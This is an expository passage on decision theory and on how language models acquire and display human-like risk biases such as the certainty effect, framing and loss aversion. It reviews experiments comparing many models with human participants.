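An agent's utility might equal money, except that ending up with nothing after refusing a certain 3,000 feels as bad as losing 1,500. B is then worth 0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 1,500, or 2,900, which is less than the certain 3,000, so the agent chooses A. The second choice has no certain option to refuse, so D is worth 800 and C 750, and the agent chooses D. The same pattern appears whenever the regret feels as bad as losing more than 1,000.

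The second trap also looks different for this agent. If they keep the free choice and plan to take B, they risk the regret, and the plan is worth a quarter of 2,900, or 725. If they pay 10 to remove A, they can no longer refuse it, and they hold a lottery worth 790. The fee buys something they value and could not have had for nothing. (The defence weakens if they would regret having paid to give up the 3,000.)

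The choices of the money managers in the previous section limit how many people this defence can cover. More than half of them chose A and D, although regret about the other option applied equally to both choices. The defence must therefore rest on the extra regret of giving up a certainty.

Critics also object that an agent who may redescribe outcomes freely can never violate an axiom, because any reversal becomes consistent once some feeling separates two outcomes that looked the same. The philosopher John Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. Choices can then violate the axioms again, but the sums and probabilities alone can't show whether someone who picks A and D has violated independence. One also has to know whether the lost certainty matters to them, and to judge whether it reasonably could.

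## How human choice patterns could pass into models trained on text

People may choose A and D because they misjudge the lotteries, or because they care about giving up a certain outcome. A language model could make the same choices for neither reason, because it learned from text in which people describe, study and make such choices. A developer who wants to remove the pattern needs to know how the model acquired it, since the remedy might be different training text, different fine-tuning or more reasoning before each answer.

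### Five routes and their predictions

| Route | How the pattern would get in | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The training text includes published experiments, and the model reproduces their results | The pattern is strongest with the famous numbers and wording |
| Imitation | People write about what they would choose, and the model continues in the same way | The pattern appears in new problems and varies with the situation described |
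| Number statistics | Some amounts and probabilities are much more common than others, which distorts how the model represents them | The pattern appears even in a model that has seen no human choices, and it changes with the frequencies |
| Human fine-tuning | People write or rate the answers used in fine-tuning, and their attitudes come with them | Different models fine-tuned on the same data become more alike |
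| Shared limits | The model, like a person, cannot weigh the numbers exactly and falls back on a rough impression | The pattern grows with the difficulty of the sum, appears in riskless problems such as Oprea's mirrors, and shrinks with more working |

Several routes can operate at once, and any of them could lead a model to choose A and D in the running example. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to change one route and hold the others fixed.

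### Amounts and probabilities as ranks

The idea behind the number-statistics route comes from decision by sampling, a theory of human choice that the psychologists Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006. It assumes that people have no inner scale of value and instead judge an amount by recalling a few others and counting how many are smaller. On average, this count gives the amount's rank among all the amounts the person remembers.

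Small sums are much more common than large ones. In payments out of British bank accounts, the frequency of an amount x falls roughly as x^−0.945. If amounts between 1 and 300 follow this rule, 50 is larger than 65% of them, 100 is larger than 78% and 150 is larger than 86%. Each extra 50 raises an amount's rank by less than the one before. This is the diminishing sensitivity built into prospect theory's value function. Stewart and colleagues explained loss aversion similarly. Small payments out are relatively more common than small payments in, so a given loss ranks higher among losses than an equal gain ranks among gains.

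English phrases for probabilities cluster near impossibility and certainty. On a curve that approximates their frequencies, a 10% chance exceeds 30% of the probabilities these phrases express, a 25% chance exceeds 39%, a 75% chance exceeds 61% and a 90% chance exceeds 70%. These ranks form an inverted S like the weights in prospect theory, though they overstate small chances even more (the theory's 1992 formula gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.186).

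Some numbers also appear far more often than others in a language model's training text. The model's internal representation of numbers could therefore acquire the same distortions, even if that text described no choices.

### A model trained only on sums

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tested this idea with Arithmetic-GPT, a language model with 10 million parameters. They trained it on a million computer-generated sums of the kind used to calculate expected values, with no words and no human choices. In one version's training data, amounts and probabilities appeared with the realistic frequencies described above, and in another's they all appeared equally often. In two control versions, the answers had random plus or minus signs, which removed much of what the model could learn about arithmetic.

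The researchers then gave the model the expected-value calculation behind each problem in choices13k and extracted its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent an input inside the model. They fitted a regression that used these embeddings to predict the share of people who chose each gamble. The table shows how much of the variance in human choices the regression explained. The last column comes from a different type of regression, tested on problems left out of the fitting, so results can be compared only within a column.

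| Source of the embeddings | Variance explained | Variance explained, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with realistic frequencies | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Sums with uniform frequencies | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Realistic frequencies, random signs | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| Uniform frequencies, random signs | 57.5% | 38.5% |
| Untrained model | 21.0% | 33.1% |

Realistic frequencies improve the prediction by only 1.5 percentage points in one column and 1.3 in the other, whereas correct answers add between 9 and 19 points. The held-out figure stayed between 55.5% and 57.7% across nine combinations of frequencies for amounts and probabilities.

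Arithmetic-GPT also never chose between gambles. The regression learned from human data how to turn embeddings into choices, so the 70.8% figure means that the embeddings contain information useful for predicting people, not that the model has their biases. Zhu and colleagues found a large difference between the two in Llama 3, a general language model that Meta released in 2024. Its embeddings explained 66.2% of the variance, but its own answers to the same problems explained only 14.2%.

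The frequencies had a clearer effect on the shape of the embeddings. When the researchers reduced each embedding to a single number, the values from the model trained on realistic frequencies traced curves like prospect theory's. The best-fitting parameters were a γ of 0.58, exponents of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, and a λ of 1.4. The other training sets produced less human-like curves. Since only the training data differed, this is causal evidence that number frequencies can distort a model's representation of numbers. The experiment did not test whether that distortion affects what a model chooses.

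### Before and after instruction tuning

Researchers can compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with its fine-tuned version to see when a pattern appears. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Instructed to Bias*, using variants of the running example. They measured the certainty effect as the share of answers favoring the smaller prize when it was certain, minus the share favoring it when both chances were scaled down. On this measure, Kahneman and Tversky's participants would score 0.45 (80% minus 35%).

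| Model family | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

A later GPT-3 version, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, scored 0.67, well above the human figure. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning creates such biases or amplifies existing ones.

However, a base model can score near zero because it is bad at answering questions. In another test, the GPT-3 base model almost always picked the last option, whatever it was. A model that did this in the lottery problems would show no certainty effect. The base version of Mistral scored 0.31 once the prompt included a few unrelated examples to show the format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. Mistral had therefore apparently already picked up the pattern in pretraining, and instruction tuning made it easier to see. The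 increase in T5 was not statistically significant, and OpenAI's versions may have differed in more than their fine-tuning.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed a better test, starting from two models whose developers had published the training data. Instruction tuning had moved only one of them towards human choices. It had raised the certainty effect in T5 from 0.09 to 0.17, but in OLMo it had moved the score from 0.00 to −0.13, the reverse of the human pattern.

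To find out whether biases came from the base model or the instruction data, one study fine-tuned T5 and OLMo each on its own instruction set and on the other's. T5's set, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks, while OLMo's, Tulu-2, consists of conversations. The study repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases.

Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, so the groups were only loosely separated. Six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral also tended to group by base model.

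The overall result hides large differences between biases. This table shows the average scores for three that matter here:

| Base model and instruction data | Certainty effect | Framing | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.07 | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| T5, Flan | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depends on the base model, while loss aversion depends on the instruction data. The certainty effect seems to depend more on the base model, but the evidence is weak. For OLMo with Tulu-2, the certainty effect was −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16 across the three seeds, a spread larger than any difference between the averages.

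The researchers changed the instruction data and the base model independently, so the experiment supports causal conclusions. But T5 and OLMo differ in network design as well as pretraining text, so the result cannot show what in the text mattered. Recall, imitation and number statistics would all produce biases that vary with the base model.

### Fine-tuning on human answers and ratings

Many developers use human ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer, and then use its scores to fine-tune the language model. Christian (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on different base models score values differently even with the same preference data and training procedure. Those built on Llama favoured words about agency and those built on Gemma words about communion. The scores used in fine-tuning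 therefore reflect the reward model's base model as well as the human ratings.

Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to make models less like people overall. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each response. Base models predicted people better than their fine-tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training as a reasoning model. In the Qwen family, the instruction-tuning gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, although the base models' predictions of people improved.

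This is compatible with the rise in the certainty effect after instruction tuning. A base model in the newer study continued the record of a particular person's session, whereas the models in the 2024 experiment gave their own answers. The newer data also range from word recognition to economic games, so a model could become less human-like on average while becoming more human-like in choices between lotteries.

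The same study includes the most direct evidence that training on human answers can pass human patterns to a model. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on participants' responses in some of the experiments, predicted people better in experiments outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on what it rewards. Centaur was rewarded for predicting what participants did, whereas most developers reward helpful and correct answers.

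Fine-tuning can also directly set a model's attitude to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Llama model to value each option at its average payoff minus a penalty for risk. The target penalty was 0.0045 per unit of risk, and the model's choices on new problems implied a penalty of 0.00456. This shows that a few adjustments can give a model a stable preference, though the target was a formula rather than human data.

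Such changes do not necessarily make models more like people. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports that, across successive OpenAI models playing a gambling game, risk-taking became more human-like while loss aversion fell below neutral. The comparison cannot isolate the cause, because the models differed in many ways.

### Copying a described majority

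The imitation route assumes that a model will adopt choices it has read about. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this by describing an imaginary experiment in the prompt. Participants were offered six coin-toss bets, each with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of between $2 and $7. In one version, participants were loss averse, and half accepted the bet with a $3 loss while most refused to risk more. In the other, they were gain seeking, and most accepted every bet except the one with a $7 loss. The stated sample was either 10,583 people or 43. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024, then decided whether to accept the same bets, with 100 runs of each version per model.

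The researchers estimated λ from the point where a model stopped accepting bets. If it risked $3 but not $4 to win $6, its λ was the average of 6/3 and 6/4, or 1.75. A model that copied the loss-averse majority and accepted the bet on which people were evenly split would also get 1.75, and one that copied the gain-seeking majority would get 0.93.

| Majority described | λ of an exact copy | Qwen 2.5: 10,583 people / 43 people | GPT-4o: 10,583 people / 43 people |
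|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 1.75 | 1.74 / 1.74 | 1.26 / 1.22 |
| Gain seeking | 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 1.07 / 1.07 |

Qwen's averages almost exactly match those of a copy. GPT-4o moved less and stayed closer to 1.10, the value for a model that accepts every bet with a positive expected value and refuses the one with equal gains and losses.

Yechiam and Tarabeih treat indifference to sample size as a sign of shallow copying, since 43 people are a poor guide to a population. This inference is weak because the best guess about what most people do is the same whether the sample is small or large, so a model with a good reason to follow the majority would make the same choice either way.

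In another, clearer experiment, they told the models about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. This choice shows only that people prefer more money. Yet the models favoured safe payments in Tenits about as strongly as when told that people had chosen fewer Tenits over more Tanas, which would indicate a preference for the currency itself.

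The researchers also gave the models summaries of papers on loss aversion and told them to answer using only that information. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 with the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which puts the human average at about 2. It was 1.04 with a reanalysis, co-written by Yechiam, that found little loss aversion, and 1.09 with no paper at all. Qwen's λ was 1.17 with the meta-analysis and 1.05 with the reanalysis. The models adopted loss aversion even though it was described as a bias, but telling a model to use only the paper is close to telling it to imitate the paper's participants.

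This is causal evidence that a description of human choices can change a model's choices. But the description came directly before the question, and a model that follows such text may not have absorbed the same habit from descriptions scattered through its pretraining data. The copying also depends on the format. When GPT-4o decided on all the bets together, describing the majority's choice affected its decisions only where gains and losses were equal, so that copying cost nothing.

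### Stories and bare numbers

If models pick up attitudes to risk from the way people write, those attitudes should vary with the subject. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote new stories about a merger, a career change, a championship game and several international disputes. Each offered the same three options in abstract points, all with an expected value of 0.5: 0.5 for certain, a 50% chance of 1 or a 25% chance of 2. Each story had two versions, one describing an opportunity and the other a threat.

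Across five models, the results varied greatly between stories. In the championship story, 89% of answers took the certain option when the game was tied, and 86% took the riskiest one when the team was behind. The career story produced the opposite pattern. There, 42% of answers took the certain option when the story offered a chance to advance, and 87% did when the industry was in decline. The merger story showed little difference. In the border dispute, the share choosing a risky option rose from about 33% to 75% when the story described a threat.

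Payne then removed the stories and gave two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, the options in mathematical notation. The models called the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers, whichever way the problem was framed. Payne concludes that the models' biases are embedded in language.

The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the mathematical prompt changed the question as well as the wording. It stated that value equaled the size of the change and asked for the action with the highest expected value, so even a model with strong attitudes to risk would have had to answer the same way. When the models had to name a single option, they always picked the certain one, which suggests that some preference for safety remained without a story.

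The stories also differ in substance. A coach whose team is 15 points behind with two minutes left has little use for a certain half point, and so has a reason to gamble that a coach in a tied game lacks. Even so, the variation between subjects fits imitation better than a general rule about gains and losses. A cleaner test would remove only the story and keep the question "Which would you choose?"

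### Whether more calculation helps

The shared-limits route is the hardest to defend with current evidence. Zhu and colleagues suggested that people might depart from expected value mostly because they miscalculate. But the version of Arithmetic-GPT whose embeddings best predicted people's choices also calculated more accurately. It gave the right answer a probability of 94% on sums with uniform frequencies and 98% on realistic ones, compared with 83% and 93% for the version trained on uniform frequencies. Errors in its answers can therefore explain little of its resemblance to people.

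*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces models' biases, as it should if the biases come from too little reasoning. It varied the amount of reasoning in models from four families, using 30 workplace scenarios that covered six biases. The reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that answered directly, and no model's biases reliably shrank as it used more reasoning tokens. In all seven models, framing effects went in the opposite direction from those in humans.

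These scenarios asked for judgments on a scale and required little arithmetic, so they are a better test of whether thinking longer reduces bias than of limits on calculating with lotteries. Some models also varied little in how much they reasoned. GPT-5.1, for example, used about 117 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. A stronger test would give models Oprea's lotteries and mirrors with easy and difficult numbers, and compare direct answers with worked ones.

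### Which routes have causal evidence

It is plausible, but largely untested, that models recall the classic experiments from their training text. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the disease problem may well be in the training data, but that would not show that a model's answer came from there. Payne's new stories make it unlikely that recalling one particular problem explains every framing effect, though a model could still apply a remembered summary of prospect theory. Researchers could test recall decisively by training two otherwise identical models, one of them on text with every account of the classic experiments removed. If that model still chose A and D, recall could not be the whole explanation.

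Fine-tuning on human answers has the strongest causal evidence, because training Centaur this way made its predictions more human-like in new experiments. The evidence for training on human ratings is much less direct. There is also causal evidence that models imitate text in their prompts and that number statistics in training text shape their internal representations, but neither finding establishes where a deployed model's choices came from. The cross-tuning experiment indicates that pretraining plays a large role in many biases, but it doesn't identify the text responsible. For the certainty effect, it remains uncertain how much comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

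## What language models choose in the classic experiments

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 tasks that psychologists had designed for people. GPT-3 behaved like people on several of them and showed a framing effect on classic problems, according to *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. Later researchers have tested many models at once, changed the numbers in the well-known problems so that a model can't simply recall the answer, and given people the same choices. Their results depend heavily on whether a model works through a problem before answering.

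### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 Americans. Fourteen were finished models, and six were intermediate versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. Everyone chose within three pairs of lotteries:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
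| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared as losses. The researchers swapped the order of the options, replaced the stated odds with lists of past outcomes, and asked for an answer alone, with a sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. This produced 324 versions, and each model answered every version 10 times.

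The researchers then correlated each model's choices with people's choices and with those of an imaginary agent that always maximises expected value. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched this agent closely, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The correlations with the agent were below 0.5 for the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for people. No commercial model resembled people much. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models were generally further away.

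Ge and colleagues call the expected-value maximiser rational, but the axioms also allow many other utility functions. The agent with square-root utility from the first section would choose option B in all three pairs of gains, disagreeing with the maximiser on two of them. A low score could therefore come from consistent caution. Such caution can't explain why the conversational models' choices depended strongly on which option came first. The reasoning models' choices hardly changed with the order.

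Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to maximising expected value. Asking for a mathematical explanation often worked less well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from maximising expected value with either request.

Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of the same open models to find out what separates the two groups. In Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 30B and Olmo 3 7B, the version trained for mathematical reasoning followed expected value much more closely. The researchers conclude that this training is a key difference, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the reasoning these models write out before they answer. Tak and colleagues found that letting models think before answering made them more consistent with the axioms, which suggests that the written reasoning itself matters.

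The Olmo 3 models add a complication because the developers built the 7B conversational version from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, so it had already received some training in reasoning. Later conversational training apparently weakened the effect.

The most recent results suggest that the difference between the two groups is shrinking. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, but 9.29 and 9.49 for OpenAI's later full-size models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. A model that takes the gamble over a sure 9 but prefers a sure 10 would score about 9.5, so GPT-5.6 was essentially risk neutral, preferring the sure amount when the two options had equal expected value. The models' separate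 reasoning phase was turned off for this comparison, although some prompts asked for an explanation before the answer.

Claude Opus 5 is an exception. It was more risk averse than the other leading models and less stable. Its certainty equivalent moved by 0.95 tokens when the options changed places and by 1.46 when the sure amounts appeared together instead of in separate prompts. Neither change had any effect on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. (Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but their figures measure variation, so higher numbers mean less stability.)

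Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. The researchers interpret this as extreme risk aversion, but refusing to choose doesn't reveal a preference for the safe option. It looks more like a failure of completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two lotteries.

### Independence

Several early models showed the common ratio effect, but the evidence on newer ones is indirect. In the previous section's comparison of base and fine-tuned models, a later version of GPT-3 showed a larger certainty effect than people did, and Mistral 7B showed a smaller one.

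None of the pairs that Ge and colleagues used can test independence. Pair 2 has the same form as the choice between A and B in the running example, but there is no scaled-down version to compare it with. However, an agent that always maximises expected value chooses B and D in the running example, so it can't show the common ratio effect. The reasoning model GPT-5.1 followed expected value almost perfectly, so it probably doesn't show the effect in similar problems. The results don't support the same inference about conversational models, which may violate independence in either direction or answer too erratically to show a clear pattern.

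Tak and colleagues' main score combines the four axioms, so a high score doesn't show how well a model did on independence, the axiom people are best known for violating. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which reviews work in this area, describes violations of the axioms as widespread but substantially less common when models use more reasoning tokens.

Language models seem to violate transitivity rarely. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joshua Foster and Joy Buchanan had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks, answering with a single token. The models ranked the investments with almost perfect consistency, and all twelve were risk averse. But moving an option to another position on the list, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model favoured one investment over another.

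The researchers describe the effect of the third option as a violation of "independence of irrelevant alternatives". This condition concerns which options are on the list, whereas the similarly named independence axiom of expected utility theory concerns mixing lotteries with a common third lottery. A model could violate either condition while satisfying the other.

### Framing

Framing effects appear in models that answer directly, and they are often larger than the effects that experimenters have found in people. The November 2026 study of information access tested six such models on four scenarios about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the safe option kept a third of what was at risk, and the gamble kept everything or nothing. Every scenario appeared once in terms of what would be saved and once in terms of what would be lost. The table shows how often each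 model chose the safe option:

| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

(The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.)

Four of the six gaps exceed the 50-point gap in Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem, a figure that later proved too high for people. The researchers also tested 198 students, who could open up to four cards with more information. When students opened at most one card, the gap was 19 points. This figure isn't directly comparable with the models' because the students saw each topic in only one wording and always saw the gain scenarios first.

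A model's gap also depends on the exact wording. Rewriting the scenarios without changing the facts or the frame shifted the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A single scenario is therefore a poor measure of how susceptible a model is to framing.

More information usually narrowed the gap, but not always. Every model's gap shrank when it could read two cards before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap was only 4 points, but GPT-4o-mini's was 66, larger than with no cards. Most of the information counted against the gamble, so some models may simply have had more reason to choose the safe option. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described as "400 people will die for certain". This version closely resembles the famous disease problem, but the experiment did not test whether the models were recalling that problem or reacting to the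 mention of deaths.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used Kahneman and Tversky's problem with the two bonuses, which presents the same final outcomes once as gains and once as losses. They asked each model both versions in one prompt and repeated the prompt 100 times. The table shows how often the four largest models gave the typical human pattern of answers on this and three other questions:

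| Effect | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe with gains, risky with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Overweighting small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the four models reversed their choice every time, even with both versions in their context. This doesn't show that the effect is twice as strong as in people, because each model's results are repeated answers from a single system at a temperature of only 0.5.

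Ge and colleagues report that people were much less sensitive to gains and losses than conversational models were, and that reasoning models were barely sensitive at all. The result for people seems to contradict decades of research because the researchers measured something different. They turned winning lotteries into losing ones, which changes the outcomes as well as the wording. Their measure gives a perfect score to anyone who switches options when gains become losses. In pair 2, someone who takes a sure gain of 3,500 but gambles to avoid a sure loss of 3,500 gets a perfect score, although this is the reflection effect that prospect theory predicts. Someone who chooses the sure option both times gets the worst possible score. The result for reasoning models is still informative because they followed expected value in both cases, but we can learn little about framing in the usual sense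 from the comparison between people and conversational models.

### Loss aversion and the parameters of prospect theory

Most recent models show little loss aversion when they choose between bets with stated odds. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, with gains and losses of up to £12. They estimated loss-aversion coefficients (λ) ranging from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means no loss aversion.

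This is well below the average of 1.955 in the human meta-analysis. But about half of the representative sample of Americans described earlier weighted small losses less than equal gains. A model with λ near 1 may therefore resemble a typical American adult betting a few dollars more than it resembles the textbook account of people.

The same experiment shows how much models differ in following expected value. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. Others did worse:

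| Model | Took the better gamble | Took the worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

GPT-4o-mini took the gamble 53.6% of the time even when its expected value was lower than the sure amount. When the two options had equal expected value, most models preferred the sure amount, as GPT-5.6 did in the experiment with tokens.

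Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each outcome would feel. When rating outcomes one at a time, nearly all the models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of the usual human asymmetry in choice. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. Two models also rated many outcomes together. Their ratings then became almost proportional to the amounts, and the extra weight on gains disappeared or reversed. People in a similar experiment had rated equal gains and losses as about equally intense.

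These ratings did not reliably predict the language models' choices better than the amounts of money did. Asking a model how much it would mind a loss therefore reveals little about which bets it will accept. People also give different answers when they choose between lotteries, price them or rate them, as the students who valued the four running-example lotteries showed.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, asked whether prospect theory describes models' choices at all. They gave seven models a set of lotteries that economists had used to estimate the theory's parameters for people. The table gives each model's estimates and the error, which is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of choices.

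| | Exponent | λ | γ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

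The fits for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B were too poor to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models behave more as prospect theory describes, but the trend is loose, since Qwen2.5 14B fitted worse than the 7B version. Loss aversion shows no stable pattern. A λ of 0.01 would mean that a model gives losses almost no weight, but it more likely reflects irregular answers than a real attitude. GPT-5-Mini's λ of exactly 4.00 may likewise reflect a limit of the estimation. The parameters also changed when the researchers replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely".

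The researchers forbade GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to calculate expected values, which reasoning models seem to rely on, so the figures for these two models don't describe their default behavior. Tak and colleagues imposed no such ban on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and found little loss aversion and an almost straight weighting function. The model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble was worth more. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, also found that most of the models they tested were risk neutral.

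The human data from Ge and colleagues are another reason to be cautious about fitted parameters. One version of prospect theory gave people an exponent of 0.87 and a γ of 0.79, close to the figures for most of the commercial models. A slightly different version fitted about equally well but gave the same people an exponent of 0.04 and a γ of 0.13, which would mean extreme risk aversion and extreme distortion of probabilities. Three pairs of lotteries are too few to determine four parameters, so whether a model's parameters look human-like can depend on the choice of formula.

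### Ambiguity

Models avoid unknown probabilities very consistently. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B all showed ambiguity aversion in all 100 of their answers to a question based on Ellsberg's. Tak and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-4B, even with thinking turned on, almost always chose a bet with a known 50% chance of winning over one with unknown odds.

The preference for the known mix is the clearest case in which a model that otherwise followed expected value made a choice that expected value does not explain. If the model had treated the unknown mix as equally likely to favour either side, both bets would have been worth the same. It may have broken the tie in favour of the more familiar or better-specified option, much as other models take the sure amount when expected values are equal.

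The question that Bini and colleagues used comes from Ellsberg's two-urn example, in which one urn holds an equal mix of red and black balls and the other holds an unknown mix. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red violates no axiom of expected utility theory, because the agent may believe that the unknown urn probably holds fewer red balls than black. But if the agent also prefers the known urn for a bet on black, no single belief about the unknown urn can explain both choices.

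A rate near 100% doesn't show that a model is more averse to ambiguity than people, whose aversion is mild on average, because the rate measures only how often the model avoids the unknown bet. A model that always breaks ties in favour of known odds would score 100% even if one extra cent were enough to make it accept the unknown bet. To measure how much a model would give up to avoid the unknown bet, an experimenter would have to raise that bet's prize until the model switched.

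### Described odds and past outcomes

Models also choose differently when they see past outcomes instead of probabilities, but their choices don't change in the same way as people's. Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn from the same lotteries. Every commercial model's choices became less like an expected-value maximiser's and more like people's. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Most open reasoning models also changed a great deal, so training for reasoning did not reliably prevent this shift.

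People did the opposite, following expected value more closely when they saw past outcomes. Part of the models' greater resemblance to people therefore came from this change in people's choices.

The commercial conversational models' choices were usually closer to expected value with lists of 100 outcomes than with lists of 20. All the lists were far shorter than the amount of text the models could process, so lack of space probably doesn't explain their departures from expected value. The models may have had trouble counting and averaging the outcomes without writing out the steps.

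Some changes between the two formats need not be mistakes. In pair 1, the expected values are so close that either option is almost equally likely to have the higher average in a list of 20 outcomes, so a model that follows the list can reasonably choose differently from one that reads the odds. The same kind of sampling error accounts for much of the description–experience gap in people.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models learn by making repeated choices with feedback, whereas the models in the previous experiment read finished lists. In one task, players drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid more at once but lost money in the long run, and the other two paid less at once but were better over time. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all did better than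 the 120 human participants.

According to a model fitted to the choices, every AI model except GPT-4o reacted more strongly to losses than people did. This doesn't contradict the weak loss aversion in other experiments, which used single bets with stated odds, where the player has nothing to learn. In a learning task, λ describes how strongly a penalty affects later choices, and avoiding a deck after a penalty can be a good strategy.

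In another task from Li and colleagues, players could see the odds. They were shown ten red and blue boxes, guessed the colour of the box that hid a coin, and decided how much to stake. People staked about a quarter of their points when the boxes were split 6 to 4 and raised their stakes as the odds improved. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% whatever the split. An expected-value maximiser would also stake as much as possible whenever the odds were better than even, but a person who disliked large losses would not want an assistant to do so for them. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked less than 30% and earned less than people did.

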